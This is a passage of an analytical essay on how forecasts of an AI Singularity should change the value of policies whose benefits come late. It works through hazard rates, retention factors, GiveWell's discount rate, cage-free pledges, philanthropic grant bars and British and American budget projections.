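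A policy's value is V with the policy minus V without it. Clancy assumes that the policy changes neither the chance of leaving the regime nor the welfare people can expect afterwards. The second half of the sum is then the same with or without the policy, so it cancels. This leaves the policy's effect within the current regime, weighted by S(t), which is the formula above with r set to 0.

The model assumes that the policy makes no difference to how good life would be after a Singularity, so there is no need to estimate how good it would be. But this assumption contains all of premise 2, so the model cannot be evidence for premise 2.

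The assumption also rules out policies that change the chance of leaving the regime. Clancy drops it when he considers human extinction, and so has to count the value of the long-run future. His two groups of forecasters then support different conclusions. With the biosecurity experts' forecasts, slower science is better in one version of the model if the future is worth more than 100 years of present welfare. With the forecasts of generalists with good track records, the future would have to be worth enormously more.

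*The Paradox of Doom* (2025) describes a related difficulty. In its model, families care about their descendants, but a higher risk of extinction makes them more impatient, so the greater the danger, the less reason they have to invest in reducing it. A government would run into the same paradox if it treated S(t) as fixed while judging a policy meant to change it. Treating S(t) as fixed seems safe enough for a pension reform or a birth-rate campaign.

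### Why not just raise the discount rate

If h is 2%, multiplying a benefit t years away by 0.98^t has almost the same effect as discounting it at 2% a year. Governments already do something like this. HM Treasury's *Discounting* (2026), the British guidance on weighing present against future benefits, uses a rate of 3.5%, made up of 0.5% for impatience, 2% because people will probably be richer later, and 1% for catastrophic and systemic risks that an ordinary appraisal leaves out.

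Freeman and Groom (2026), in *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, an independent review for the Treasury, recommend moving the risk of obsolescence out of the discount rate and into the estimate of each project's benefits. They point out that any adjustment to the rate has an equivalent adjustment to the benefits, so both methods can give the same present value. For a Singularity, adjusting the benefits has a clear advantage because r can differ from one policy to the next, whereas a higher rate discounts everything due in 2060 equally.

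An analyst could also count the same risk twice, once in the official rate and again in S(t). Freeman and Groom keep the 1%, but they justify it as a premium for projects whose benefits rise and fall with the economy. With that justification, an analyst can use their rate and the formula together. The British government cut its headline rate to 3% in November, according to University of York (2026), and accepted 15 of the review's 23 recommendations in full and five in part.

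### A late reform and an early one

Suppose a ministry has the staff for only one of two reforms. The late reform brings 2 units of benefit a year from 2061 to 2080, or 40 in total. The early reform brings 1 unit a year from 2028 to 2037, or 10 in total. The figures are invented.

First assume that r is 0, that the early reform is safe, and that the late reform's value depends only on whether a Singularity comes by the end of 2060. If c is the credence that it does, the late reform is worth 40 × (1 − c). That is 20 units at a credence of 50%, 4 at 90%, and 2 at 95%. The early reform is worth 10 units at any credence, so the two reforms are equal in value at 75%.

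In general, the break-even credence is 1 minus the ratio of the early benefit to the late one. If the late benefit is ten times as large as the early one, the break-even credence is 90%, and if it is twenty times as large, 95%. At Alexander's credence of 90–95% in a Singularity before 2100, a policy whose benefit arrives in 2100 would need to offer ten to twenty times as much as a safe alternative whose benefit arrives now. Some policies might meet that standard, but we couldn't identify them if we dismissed the whole scenario.

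A five-point rise in the credence lowers the late reform's value by two units, which is a larger share of that value when the credence is already high. Going from 10% to 15% lowers the value from 36 units to 34, a loss of about 6%, while going from 90% to 95% lowers it from 4 units to 2, a loss of half. A further rise to 99% would leave 0.4 units.

The halving does not affect the choice between these two reforms, since the early one wins at both 90% and 95%. The decision would change only if the credence crossed 75%. The difference between 90% and 95% matters when the alternative is worth less. If the early reform were worth 3 units instead of 10, the late one would win at 90% and lose at 95%. The difference also matters to anyone who ranks many policies by benefit per pound. A late policy's score halves between those two credences, and few people could say with any confidence which of the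 two they hold.

The retention factor affects the value more. If the credence stays at 95% but a tenth of the late reform's benefit would survive a Singularity, the value is 40 × (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.1), or 5.8 units instead of 2. Nearly two-thirds of that, 3.8 units, comes from the world after the Singularity.

| Credence in a Singularity by the end of 2060 | Late reform, r = 0 | Late reform, r = 0.1 | Late reform, r = 0.5 |
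|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 36 | 36.4 | 38 |
| 50% | 20 | 22 | 30 |
| 75% | 10 | 13 | 25 |
| 90% | 4 | 7.6 | 22 |
| 95% | 2 | 5.8 | 21 |
| 99% | 0.4 | 4.4 | 20.2 |

At a credence of 10%, raising r from 0 to 0.1 adds only 0.4 units, which a ministry could reasonably ignore. At 95%, it adds 3.8. A one-point change in r then matters about as much as a one-point change in the credence, but there is much more room to disagree about r. Going from 95% to complete certainty of a Singularity lowers the policy's value by at most 2 units, while r could be anywhere from 0 to 1, a range of 38 units. So someone already confident that a Singularity is coming has more to gain from thinking about what would survive it than from refining the date.

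The retention factor r also changes the break-even credence, which is 0.75 / (1 − r) in this example. The late reform is worth more at credences below about 83% if r is 0.1, and below about 94% if r is 0.2. If r is 0.25 or higher, the late reform is worth at least as much as the early one at any credence, because a quarter of its 40 units equals the early reform's full value.

So far a unit in 2070 has counted as much as a unit in 2030, which is defensible if the units are welfare. If they are money, ordinary discounting greatly reduces the value of later units, even without a Singularity. At the rates that Freeman and Groom recommend for standard projects, 3% a year for thirty years and 2.5% for the next forty-five, the late reform's 40 units shrink to about 11.6 and the early reform's 10 to about 8.3. The break-even credence falls from 75% to 29%. A finance ministry that discounts in the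 usual way might therefore drop the late reform at a credence that most AI forecasters would think cautious.

### From a date to a yearly hazard

Forecasters usually give a probability for one date, but the formula requires S(t) for every year in which the policy produces benefits. The simplest way to estimate S(t) for the other years is to assume that the yearly hazard, the chance of a Singularity in a given year if none has happened before, is constant.

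If there is a 50% chance of a singularity between 2026 and 2050, the chance of going 24 years without one is also 50%. With a constant annual hazard h, (1 − h)^24 = 0.5, so h is 1 − 0.5^(1/24), or about 2.8%. Dividing 50% by 24 gives 2.1%, which is too low because each year's hazard applies only to futures in which a singularity hasn't already happened.

Carrying the 2.8% forward gives a 63% chance of a Singularity by the end of 2060 and 88% by 2100, which is just under Alexander's range. The chance of no Singularity by 2065, when the OECD expects the reformed Korean pension fund to run out, is 32%. Linear interpolation between Alexander's two figures gave 37%, so the choice of method makes little difference for that fund.

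Clancy added three annual probabilities to get his own hazard. For transformative AGI he used 1.6%, based on the judges of the contest that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders entered. The midpoint of the judges' range for AGI by 2043 is 27.5%, or 1.6% a year over twenty years. For extinction from other causes he used 0.08%, based on estimates by the philosopher Toby Ord. For a major economic break he used 0.3%, because an economist had found only one lasting break in the productivity trend in roughly 300 years, in the 1930s. The total is just under 2%, which he rounded up.

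These three events would affect a pension reform very differently. Extinction would end it. The break of the 1930s was a change in how fast productivity grew, and the American Social Security system, which dates from that decade, is still paying pensions. Counting such a break as a complete loss overstates the damage, though at 0.3% a year it makes little difference to the total. Most of the total comes from the AGI estimate, which is a forecast of a capability, not of a Singularity. On the other hand, the judges' numbers date from 2023, and most forecasts have since moved to earlier dates.

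Clancy also worked out much lower rates, between 0.05% and 0.7% a year, from a tournament in which experts and generalist forecasters debated long-run risks. At 0.2%, roughly the middle of that range, the world would have an even chance of still looking much as it does now in 350 years. He thought this too conservative, partly because the tournament's questions stopped at 2100 and covered only catastrophes and very rapid growth.

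The table applies the full formula to both reforms, year by year, with r = 0. Its third row treats the whole 1% in HM Treasury's guidance as a hazard, although that figure includes a small premium for systemic risk.

| Source of the rate | Yearly hazard | Chance of no such change by the end of 2060 | Late reform | Early reform |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament, low end, in Clancy | 0.05% | 98% | 39.1 | 10.0 |
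| Tournament, high end, in Clancy | 0.7% | 79% | 29.3 | 9.6 |
| HM Treasury's catastrophe allowance | 1% | 71% | 25.6 | 9.4 |
| Clancy's choice | 2% | 50% | 16.4 | 8.8 |
| Even chance by 2050 | 2.8% | 37% | 11.2 | 8.3 |

The late reform is worth more than the early one in every row, although at an even chance of a Singularity by 2050 it has lost nearly three-quarters of its value. At a 50% chance of no Singularity by 2060, it is worth 16.4 units rather than the 20 given by the simple calculation, because a Singularity could still come between 2061 and 2080 and cut the benefits short. The simple calculation also slightly overstates the value of the early reform. The two errors move the break-even point in opposite directions and almost cancel. The full sum puts that point at a hazard of 3.6% a year, or a credence of about 72% in a Singularity by the end of 2060, close to the 75% from the simple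 version.

### Why one constant hazard misleads

Hardly anyone who thinks about the subject believes the hazard is constant, although the assumption is convenient. Many people are unsure which of two kinds of world they are in. In one, AI research accelerates itself and a Singularity could come in any year. In the other, the bottlenecks that Thorstad describes persist and there is no Singularity for a very long time.

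Suppose someone gives each world a 50% chance, with a hazard of 30% a year in the fast world and 1% in the slow one. The average hazard is 15.5%, which gives the correct 84.5% chance of no Singularity in the first year. Over twenty years, however, a constant hazard of 15.5% gives about a 3% chance of no Singularity, while calculating the chance in each world separately and then averaging gives about 41%. Almost all of that 41% comes from the slow world, which started with half the probability and has lost less than a fifth of it.

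If ten years pass without a Singularity, the person should be about 97% sure of living in the slow world, because in the fast world one would very probably have happened by then. This change in credence lowers the hazard for the following year to slightly under 2%, from 15.5% at the start, even though the hazard within each world stays the same.

The choice of method reverses the ministry's decision. With a constant hazard of 15.5%, the early reform is worth more (3.8 units against 0.03), but with the mixture, the late reform is worth more (12.8 against 5.5). Raising the fast world's hazard from 30% to 60% would still leave the late reform worth 12.8. The value of benefits after 2060 depends mainly on how much credence the slow world gets, which depends on the dispute between Thorstad and his opponents.

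The same mistake is easy to make with short-range forecasts. The person with the mixed view would put the chance of a Singularity within five years at 44%. A colleague who heard only that number could convert it into a constant hazard of about 11% a year and conclude that there was a 2% chance of reaching the end of 2060 without a Singularity. The forecaster would say 36%. Most of the late 2026 forecasts are about the next few years, so anyone who extrapolates from them this way will dismiss late-benefit policies much too quickly.

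Long tails also appear in models of the intelligence explosion itself. In *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) model fully automated AI research in which improvements arrive at random moments and each one brings the next sooner. Growth runs away only if the ratio of the returns to research effort to the rising difficulty of finding ideas is above 1. One estimate they use gives this ratio a 90% credible interval of 0.727 to 2.094. For a distribution that fits this interval, the chance of runaway growth is about 74%.

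If growth runs away, the median wait in the model is 17.3 months, but the wait is longer than five years in 15% of those cases and longer than ten in 7.4%. A constant hazard with the same median would leave 9% after five years and less than 1% after ten. The long waits come from ratios just above 1, where each improvement speeds up the next by very little. In this long tail, doubling the length of time roughly halves the chance that the wait exceeds it, whereas under a constant hazard it squares the chance, so that 1% becomes 0.01%.

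Despite the 17-month median, the model leaves about a 31% chance of no explosion within ten years, including the 26% of cases in which growth never runs away. Li and colleagues offer these numbers as an illustration, not a forecast, and the model measures time from when AI research is fully automated, which it was not in late 2026. Even so, a short median can leave a substantial chance of a long delay outside the model too, because the tail comes from uncertainty about the growth parameter, which nobody knows.

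Economists who set discount rates have reached a similar conclusion. HM Treasury lowers its standard rate from 3.5% to 3% after thirty years and to 2.5% after seventy-five because the numbers behind the rate are uncertain. As in the mixture, futures with high rates soon contribute almost nothing to the average, and futures with low rates dominate it. Freeman and Groom find that ordinary fluctuations in British consumption are too small to justify much of a decline. They find a larger one, of 0.75 percentage points over a century, only when they include uncertainty about which growth regime the country will be in. Uncertainty about a Singularity is much larger, and in the mixture the hazard falls by more than 13 points in ten years. Freeman and Groom also warn that long-term appraisals are extremely sensitive to the rate, because a small error compounds every year.

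The hazard can also rise over time. Alexander's newer figures put the century-a-year AI some time after AGI, so the hazard should be lower in 2028 than in 2040. If there were no chance of a Singularity before 2038 and an even chance of one by 2050, the early reform would keep all 10 of its units, whereas a constant hazard of 2.8% a year would remove 1.7 of them. A single number can't represent the pattern many forecasters seem to expect, in which the hazard starts low, climbs through the 2030s, and then falls because the longer we go without a Singularity, the more likely it is that we live in the slow world.

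The ministry needs only the probability that no Singularity will have come by about 2033, in the middle of the early reform's payments, and the probability that none will have come by about 2070, in the middle of the late reform's. It can ask forecasters for both directly.

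## Real estimates recalculated with a higher chance of a Singularity

The ministry's two reforms were hypothetical, but charities, foundations and budget offices make the same calculation when deciding how to spend real money. Most of them use probabilities for transformative AI, which may be too high for Vinge's Singularity because transformative AI could arrive without one.

### GiveWell's discount rate

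GiveWell, an American organisation that recommends charities by how much good they do per dollar, has discounted future income gains at 4% a year. Of this, 1.7 percentage points reflect the expectation that people in poor countries will become richer. Another 0.9 points reflect non-monetary benefits, which are worth more if they come early because they compound. The remaining 1.4 points are for "temporal uncertainty", meaning the possibility of catastrophe, political instability or a change in the structure of the economy.

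*GiveWell should use shorter TAI timelines* (OscarD, 2022) argued that the 1.4 points were too few. At the time, Ajeya Cotra gave a 50% chance of transformative AI (TAI) by 2040, which OscarD converted into a constant yearly hazard of 3.8%. The median date in a survey of 738 experts was 2059, which implies a hazard of 1.9%. OscarD assumed that most of GiveWell's 1.4 points were for dangers other than AI, added a rough allowance for those, and got a total discount rate of 7% from Cotra's date and about 5% from the survey's. The estimated cost-effectiveness of deworming charities falls by 19% at a 5% discount rate and by 45–46% at 7%.

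Deworming is so sensitive to the discount rate because the children who take the pills are expected to benefit mainly as adults, through higher earnings. A simple example comes close to OscarD's results. Suppose a treatment raises someone's income by the same amount every year for forty years, starting eight years after the pill. Raising the discount rate from 4% to 5% cuts the present value of that gain by 19%, and raising it from 4% to 7% cuts it by 45%.

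A bed net protects a child from malaria over the next few years. Rethink Priorities' *A review of GiveWell's discount rate* explains that GiveWell discounts health benefits only for temporal uncertainty. If the discount for temporal uncertainty rose from 1.4% to 4.4%, preventing a death two years from now would count for about 6% less. Bed nets also raise children's later earnings, and the value of those earnings would fall much more. Even so, GiveWell did not expect a discount rate of 10% to change its list of top charities.

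Bed nets keep much of their estimated value partly because GiveWell counts the benefit of averting a death at the time the death is averted, although the child may live another sixty years. If everyone died in 2040, a child saved in 2027 would get only thirteen of those years, and bed nets would lose much of their value too. If AI instead made everyone rich and healthy, the saved life might be longer and better than GiveWell assumes, while a small increase in adult earnings might hardly matter. SoGive, which also analyses charities, objects that GiveWell applies temporal uncertainty inconsistently across outcomes.

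The 7% rate also assumes that transformative AI changes the lives of poor people as soon as it exists. If it took ten years to affect wages in the countries where deworming charities work, the income gain in the example would lose 27% of its value instead of 45%. But many forecasts have moved to earlier dates since 2022, so OscarD's method would now give a higher rate. OscarD acknowledged that the constant rate was a simplification.

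In 2023, GiveWell commissioned Rethink Priorities to review its discount rate. Rethink Priorities recommended 4.3%, because of a higher forecast of economic growth in sub-Saharan Africa and South Asia and a correction to a formula. It tentatively advised GiveWell to leave the allowance for temporal uncertainty unchanged. SoGive recommended 4.8%, mostly because of catastrophic risk, though it did not consider its estimate of that risk robust.

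The 4% rate was still under discussion in January 2026, when *Evaluation Summary and Metrics* (Kuruc, Jamison and colleagues, 2026) summarised three evaluations of the Rethink Priorities review. *Evaluation 2 of "A review of GiveWell's discount rate"* (2026) found both 4.0% and 4.3% reasonable, but considered the choice between them pointless because the right rates for different regions probably differ by at least 0.3 percentage points.

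A more technical disagreement affects the estimate far more. GiveWell makes two assumptions about how fast extra money loses value as people get richer. It assumes a faster decline when it sets the discount rate than when it values income gains. Rethink Priorities recommended using one assumption for both. If GiveWell used the slower decline in both places, the discount rate would fall to 2.3%, and the income gain in the example would be worth 47% more than at 4%. This would move the estimate about as far as Cotra's date does, but in the opposite direction.

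The first two changes in the table come from the example, and the others from SoGive and OscarD.

| Discount rate | Reason | Value of deworming compared with 4% |
|---|---|---|
| 2.3% | Extra money loses its value at the slower rate throughout | About 47% higher |
| 4.3% | Growth forecast and corrected formula | About 6% lower |
| 4.8% | Mostly catastrophic risk | About 15% lower |
| 5% | Transformative AI, median 2059 | 19% lower |
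| 7% | Transformative AI, even chance by 2040 | 45–46% lower |

### Cage-free pledges

Animal welfare groups such as Anima International persuade food companies to promise that they will stop buying eggs from caged hens. The value of a promise depends on how long it keeps making a difference. An analysis of Anima International's work in Poland used a curve for the probability that the promises are still relevant after a given number of years, with a median of 37 years.

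Lizka and Ben_West (2025), in *A shallow review of what transformative AI means for animal welfare*, proposed a steeper curve with a median of 9 years. They expect almost everything about the world to be different by about 2035, and they count nothing that a pledge might achieve after such a change. They describe their model as a discount of 10% a year, but a constant 10% would give a median of about 6.6 years, so their curve must fall more slowly, at least at first. A constant discount of 7.4% a year would give a median of 9 years, and 1.9% would give a median of 37 years.

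If the yearly chance of a Singularity is constant and a pledge does the same amount of good each year it remains relevant, going from 37 years to 9 removes about three-quarters of the pledge's value. If only the first ten years are counted, the loss is about a quarter. The new curve therefore weakens the case for a campaign much less if the campaign can justify its cost within a decade.

Lizka and Ben_West feel "fairly strongly" that analysts should apply some discount of this kind, even one as simple as 10% a year. They do not strongly endorse their curve, which they call oversimplified, and they are unsure how much discounting would change advocates' priorities. The review took about two days, and they present it as rough research notes.

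They concluded that radical changes to the animal welfare field were not yet warranted, but that advocates should generally prefer work that produces results quickly. They were sceptical, for example, of lobbying against harmful uses of AI on factory farms, partly because new regulations would take years to have an effect. They would have been sceptical even without the discount, because they had found no specific project that looked promising.

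### Coefficient Giving's lower bar

Coefficient Giving is a large philanthropic funder that works with Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. In July 2026, it raised its commitment to GiveWell's recommendations for the year from $175 million to $1 billion. It also lowered the bar for its grants in global health and wellbeing from about 2,000x to about 1,000x. At 1,000x, each dollar must do as much good as giving $1,000 to someone who earns $50,000 a year. For health programmes, the new bar allows spending up to $100 to save a year of healthy life, up from about $50.

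According to Coefficient Giving's *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell's Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026), the main reason for the increase was that the funder expects Good Ventures and other donors to have much more to give in the coming years. The best opportunities will then be harder to find, so it makes sense to fund more of them now, and charities also need time to grow before they can use larger sums. Much of the expected money depends on the value of "extremely volatile assets", which Coefficient Giving does not name. If they include shares in AI companies, the main reason for the increase also depends on how AI develops.

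AI was "a secondary factor". Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures generally expect that transformative AI, if people handle it safely, could make the world so much richer that it would need fewer global health donations. A higher probability of transformative AI or an earlier expected date is therefore a reason to spend a fixed budget sooner. Two of Coefficient Giving's leaders have different timelines, and the funder calls the implications for its health work "more nuanced". A third reason was that Good Ventures has long preferred to spend faster.

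The argument about late-benefit policies also applies to savings. A foundation that keeps a dollar until 2040 is assuming that there will still be people then whom a dollar can help. Suppose it can make a 1,000x grant today or wait for a 2,000x grant, and its money earns nothing in the meantime. The two are equally good if there is a 50% chance that the later grant will be worth nothing. That would be very pessimistic for a grant only a few years away, but Coefficient Giving could halve its bar without being that pessimistic, because it expected later opportunities to get worse anyway as more donors arrived. The halving is therefore weak evidence of how likely anyone thinks transformative AI is.

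The extra money will mostly produce early benefits. Recent grants that GiveWell recommended include vaccinations in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and an antibiotic given to infants in Burkina Faso to prevent deaths in early childhood. Coefficient Giving chose GiveWell partly because direct delivery of health programmes is easier to expand than the advocacy and scientific research it funds elsewhere. Someone worried about a Singularity would have reason to make the same choice, since research and advocacy often take longer to help people.

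Coefficient Giving describes the increase as a one-off. GiveWell's *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026) reports $418 million in grants in 2025 and projects a 2026 total near or above $1 billion.

### Official budget projections

Governments publish some of the longest forecasts used for policy, and these assume that AI will make little difference. *Fiscal risks and sustainability* (2026), from Britain's Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), covers the fifty years to 2075–76. In its baseline scenario, output per hour worked grows by an average of 1.4% a year. The OBR's central estimate is that AI will add 0.2 percentage points a year to productivity growth over the next decade, with alternatives ranging from under 0.1 to 0.8.

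The OBR also has a higher-productivity scenario, partly to allow for a larger effect from AI. Productivity grows by about 1.8% a year in that scenario, which is still slower than Britain's average of about 2.5% between 1975 and 2007. By 2075–76, the economy is almost 17% larger than in the baseline. Explosive growth would double the economy in under three years, compared with nearly fifty in the baseline.

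Even this small change in growth has a large effect on public debt. Debt in 2075–76 is lower by about 120% of GDP, and its unsustainable rise starts nearly twenty years later. But most of the improvement depends on future governments not spending the extra revenue. If public spending excluding interest stays constant as a share of GDP, the reduction in debt is small.

A separate scenario covers AI's possible effect on wages. Wages and salaries fall from 40% of GDP to 20%, while total GDP stays the same. Tax revenue is nearly 4% of GDP lower than in the baseline because the government taxes wages more heavily than profits. The OBR calls the scenario highly stylised. It is useful for isolating the effect on tax, but it is a strange picture of transformative AI because machines take over a large part of the economy without making it any bigger. None of the OBR's scenarios comes close to a Singularity.

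The omission matters for the OBR's main message that acting early is much cheaper than acting late. To keep debt at 95% of GDP in the mid-2070s, the government would need spending cuts or tax rises worth 3.8% of GDP a year from 2031–32, or 8% a year if it waited until the early 2050s. But this comparison assumes that the debt problem will still exist in the 2050s. If there is an even chance that a Singularity will have removed it by then, the expected cost of waiting is 4% of GDP a year for about half as many years, so waiting looks cheaper.

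I would not advise a finance minister to rely on that calculation. It leaves out the higher interest rates that rising debt would probably cause and the risk that investors suddenly lose confidence, both of which could do damage well before the 2050s. It also assumes that a Singularity would rescue the public finances, whereas the OBR's scenario for wages shows one way AI could harm them.

The American projections also assume that AI will have little effect. The US Congressional Budget Office (CBO, 2026) projects that federal debt will rise from 101% of GDP in 2026 to 120% in 2036. In this forecast, AI improves productivity by only about 0.1 percentage points, according to Axios' *Deficits to stay high, fiscal trajectory "not sustainable"* (2026), and growth settles at 1.8% a year. The previous outlook had not highlighted generative AI as a factor, according to Third Way's *How Will AI Impact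 the Federal Budget*. American Action Forum's *CBO Projects Troubling Long-Term Budget Outlook* reports that debt will reach 175% of GDP by 2056 in CBO's longer projection.

CBO's *How Changes in Economic Conditions Might Affect the Federal Budget* (2026) models four alternative economic scenarios, all of which make the deficit larger. Each adds between $166 billion and $379 billion to a ten-year total of $24.4 trillion, an increase of less than 2%.

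The Trump administration more optimistically projects growth of 3% a year, seemingly in part because of AI, according to the Washington Examiner's *Can AI avert the impending federal budget crisis?* (2026). Together with higher tariffs and lower interest rates, this halves the projected deficit over ten years instead of doubling it. The higher growth rate would make the economy about 12% larger than CBO expects after a decade, which is a large difference for the budget but far short of a Singularity. Outside economists have estimated that AI could reduce US deficits by $2.2 trillion. Bove (2026) reports in *AI could wipe $2.2 trillion off the national debt, but there's a catch* that longer lives, a shrinking labour force and an AI arms race could offset some of the savings.

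CBO (2026) aims for the middle of the range of likely outcomes, which also limits how much a small chance of a Singularity could affect its forecast. If it added a 10% chance of explosive growth to its present range, the middle outcome would move only to what is now the 56th percentile, however explosive the growth was. An expected value, like those of the ministry's two reforms, would move much further. So an official forecaster could give a Singularity a 10% chance and still publish almost the same central projection.

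### Which estimates move

Adding 3 percentage points to the yearly chance of a Singularity reduces the expected value of a benefit due in two years by about 6%, one due in ten years by 26%, and one due in thirty years by 60%, if no benefits continue after a Singularity. Deworming and long-lasting pledges are therefore much more sensitive to the forecast than bed nets.

Whether a lower estimate changes a decision depends on how close the programme was to being rejected. GiveWell lowered its bar from 8x to 6x in 2026, and Coefficient Giving calculates that its new bar is about 4.5x in GiveWell's units. A deworming programme that scored 10x at a discount rate of 4% would score about 5.5x at 7%, which is below GiveWell's bar but above Coefficient Giving's. A programme that started at 15x would still be above both.

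## Whether a Singularity cancels what a policy achieved

The calculations for deworming and cage-free pledges assumed a retention factor of 0, and premise 2 requires a factor close to 0. In July 2025, Clatterbuck, a philosopher at Rethink Priorities, and a co-author examined a claim they kept hearing from charity workers and donors, that powerful AI will soon make work on other problems useless. They distinguished three reasons for believing it. If AI does what people want, it may solve the problems anyway, and if it doesn't, it may kill everyone. Even if people and their problems survive, the world may change so much that today's plans no longer work.

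The retention factor measures the difference a policy makes, not whether it is still in force. A pension law could still be in force in 2070 but make no difference because everyone is rich, while a vaccination programme that closed decades earlier could still make a difference because the people it saved are alive.

### If AI solves the problem anyway

This reason is most convincing for problems that persist mainly because nobody knows how to solve them. Suppose a human research programme would deliver a good malaria vaccine in 2045, but a superhuman AI delivers one in 2035. The human programme then makes no difference after 2035, however well it was going. Nobody makes money from malaria, so no industry would use AI to keep the disease around.

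Inventing something doesn't get it to the people who need it. Good HIV drugs already exist, but patients lost access when the United States cut the programmes that delivered them. Someone also has to build the factories, find the electricity and satisfy the regulators. An AI that obeys human law would obey bad laws too. Harris (2025), in *Animal advocates should respond to transformative AI maybe arriving soon*, repeats a warning that a European ban on cultivated meat, which companies grow from cells without raising an animal, could last for decades. People who defend a harmful practice will also have AI. Meat companies, for example, could use it to lobby, advertise and make factory farms cheaper.

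*AI probably won't make factory farms obsolete* estimates a 32% chance that AI ends factory farming, by multiplying an 80% chance that transformative AI makes cultivated meat possible by a 40% chance that such meat then supplies most of the market. The robots and cheap materials that would lower the price of cultivated meat would also lower the price of chicken. When both cost almost nothing compared with people's incomes, people will eat whichever they prefer, and only 13% of consumers now say they would prefer cultivated meat. The essay acknowledges that the 40% is a guess, and the whole estimate assumes that humans as we know them still exist.

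The argument from delay is weaker than the argument from opposition. AI could design a better production process, and investors made rich by AI could pay for many plants at once, so construction might take only a couple of years. When a commenter raised this, Clatterbuck agreed that building capacity was not much of a bottleneck and relied instead on the social and legal barriers. The hope that AI will solve a problem is therefore a strong argument against malaria research but a weak one against a campaign with an organised opponent. A pension deficit is somewhere in between, because enough wealth would fill it, but somebody would still have to decide to give pensioners a share.

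### If misaligned AI kills everyone

Misaligned AI is AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend. If it killed everyone, no people, laws or institutions would remain to preserve a policy's benefits, so the retention factor would be 0. Someone who thinks this is the most likely result of building superhuman AI has good reason to work on preventing it and treat nearly everything else as a distraction.

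Extinction would remove a policy's benefits only in the futures where it happens. If one Singularity in ten ended in extinction, every retention factor would be a tenth lower. Nuclear war could also make most policy work pointless, but governments have kept reforming pensions since 1945 despite that risk.

The difference may be one of degree, but it is large. Toby Ord, whose estimates Clancy used for other causes of extinction, put the chance of an existential catastrophe within a century at about one in a thousand for nuclear war and one in ten for AI. (Existential catastrophe is a slightly wider category than extinction because it includes the permanent ruin of humanity's prospects.) Other people's estimates for AI are much higher. Even so, the risk of extinction reduces the expected value of all late benefits by the same proportion. It strengthens the case for early benefits over late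 ones, but it doesn't help anyone choose between two policies whose benefits arrive in the same decade, unless one of them makes extinction less likely.

### If today's plans stop working

Lizka and Ben_West make the best case that disruption alone is enough to cancel what a policy achieved. They count a policy's effects after the change as about zero unless there is a specific and compelling reason to expect them to last. They therefore cut the estimated median life of a cage-free pledge from 37 years to 9. They ask whether McDonald's would keep its pledge about eggs once machines did all the work and the economy had changed radically. McDonald's might not exist by then, and cages might not either. West adds in a comment that companies already feel justified in dropping their pledges when egg prices rise 40%, and robots taking over management would give them a stronger justification.

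Clatterbuck and the co-author give several answers. Some facts, such as whether chickens can suffer, will probably stay the same, so research on them would keep its value. A movement that stops work until the outcome is clear will lose the people who know the subject. And if nobody can tell whether AI will help a plan or hinder it, the possibilities cancel out and the present plan is still the best choice.

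Both sides argue from ignorance, but they get opposite results because they centre their uncertainty on different numbers. Suppose a pledge would spare a million hens a year from cages. If a Singularity is as likely to raise that figure as to lower it, the best estimate stays at a million and the retention factor is 1. Lizka and Ben_West think instead that the pledge's effect on the transformed world is about as likely to be bad as good, which makes the best estimate zero. For a company's promise, zero seems closer to the truth, because it is easy to think of ways the promise could come to nothing and hard to think of many that would double its effect. But that judgment relies on knowing how companies' promises work, and ignorance alone is no reason to prefer either number.

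The same uncertainty threatens work on AI. A rule about AI written in 2026 applies to companies, training methods and courts that may not exist after the change either. Lizka and Ben_West apply their own standard to attempts to give AI models kinder attitudes to animals, and doubt that the attitudes would reach much later models. Still, some AI work has an advantage that pension reform lacks. A safety test that keeps a dangerous model off the market in 2028 has to work only in 2028, and if it changes how the Singularity turns out, the effect lasts because the outcome does. A licensing law meant to govern AI companies in the 2050s has no such advantage, and it should get the same discount as a pension law for the 2050s. (AI work might still be more valuable than other work that kept all its value, which is a separate argument.)

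### Whether the future can be half transformed

Much of the case against cancellation assumes that AI could change the world a great deal while farm lobbies, regulators and shoppers carry on roughly as before. Dickens (2026) argues in *The Future Will Be Weirder Than That* that there is "no plausible middle ground" in which AI is transformative and factory farming persists. In Dickens's view, AI progress will either slow down, because it hits a natural limit or people decide to stop, or lead to superintelligence and a radically strange future with digital minds and self-replicating space probes. An AI that thinks a hundred times faster than people could make five centuries of technical progress in roughly five years.

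Dickens criticises the forecast, made by some animal advocates, that AGI will make cultivated meat cheap but the agricultural lobby will block it, as it does today. These advocates expect AGI to transform the technology but not the politics, although the same AI could do the work of lobbyists, officials and campaigners. The criticism seems fair. They could reasonably decline to forecast the politics of 2050, but assuming that they will resemble those of 2026 is also a forecast. The criticism therefore weakens the argument from opposition above.

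An earlier exchange shows what the disagreement means for the retention factor. Commenting on Lizka and Ben_West, the animal welfare funder Lewis Bollard listed six possible states of the McDonald's pledge in 2050:

1. No physical humans are left.
2. Humans remain but eat completely different food.
3. They eat similar food but no longer want McDonald's.
4. The world changes radically and McDonald's survives.
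5. AGI turns out to be about as important as the internet.
6. There is no AGI.

The pledge matters only in the last three scenarios, and Bollard did not think these were obviously less likely than the others. Dickens replied with probabilities of 65% for the first scenario (including a 50% chance that everyone dies), 15% for the second and 15% for the last, which leaves 5% for the rest.

The last two of Bollard's futures contain no Singularity, so the formula already counts them in S(t), the chance that none has happened yet. The other four contain something like one, and the pledge survives in only one of them. If all six futures were equally likely, the pledge's retention factor would be low, at 0.25. On Dickens's numbers, it would be lower still, at most 5 divided by 85, or about 0.06, even if all of the remaining 5% went to the future in which McDonald's survives. A good part of the dispute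 is about premise 1, since equal odds give a one-in-three chance of no Singularity by 2050 and Dickens gives about half that.

Several readers objected to the 2026 essay. One, writing as Hazo, pointed out that if AI is aligned, humans will still be here and may still want meat from real animals. Another, titotal, compared today's forecasters to someone in 1965, who would have been baffled by a future with immensely powerful pocket computers and no human spaceflight beyond the Moon. James Özden argued that if the future gets that strange, there may be little anyone can do now to influence it, so advocates can do most good in the less strange futures. Dickens replied that the essay was not an argument against ordinary animal advocacy, and conceded that planning for worlds without AGI has value and that someone who finds AI too unpredictable may reasonably leave it out of the decision.

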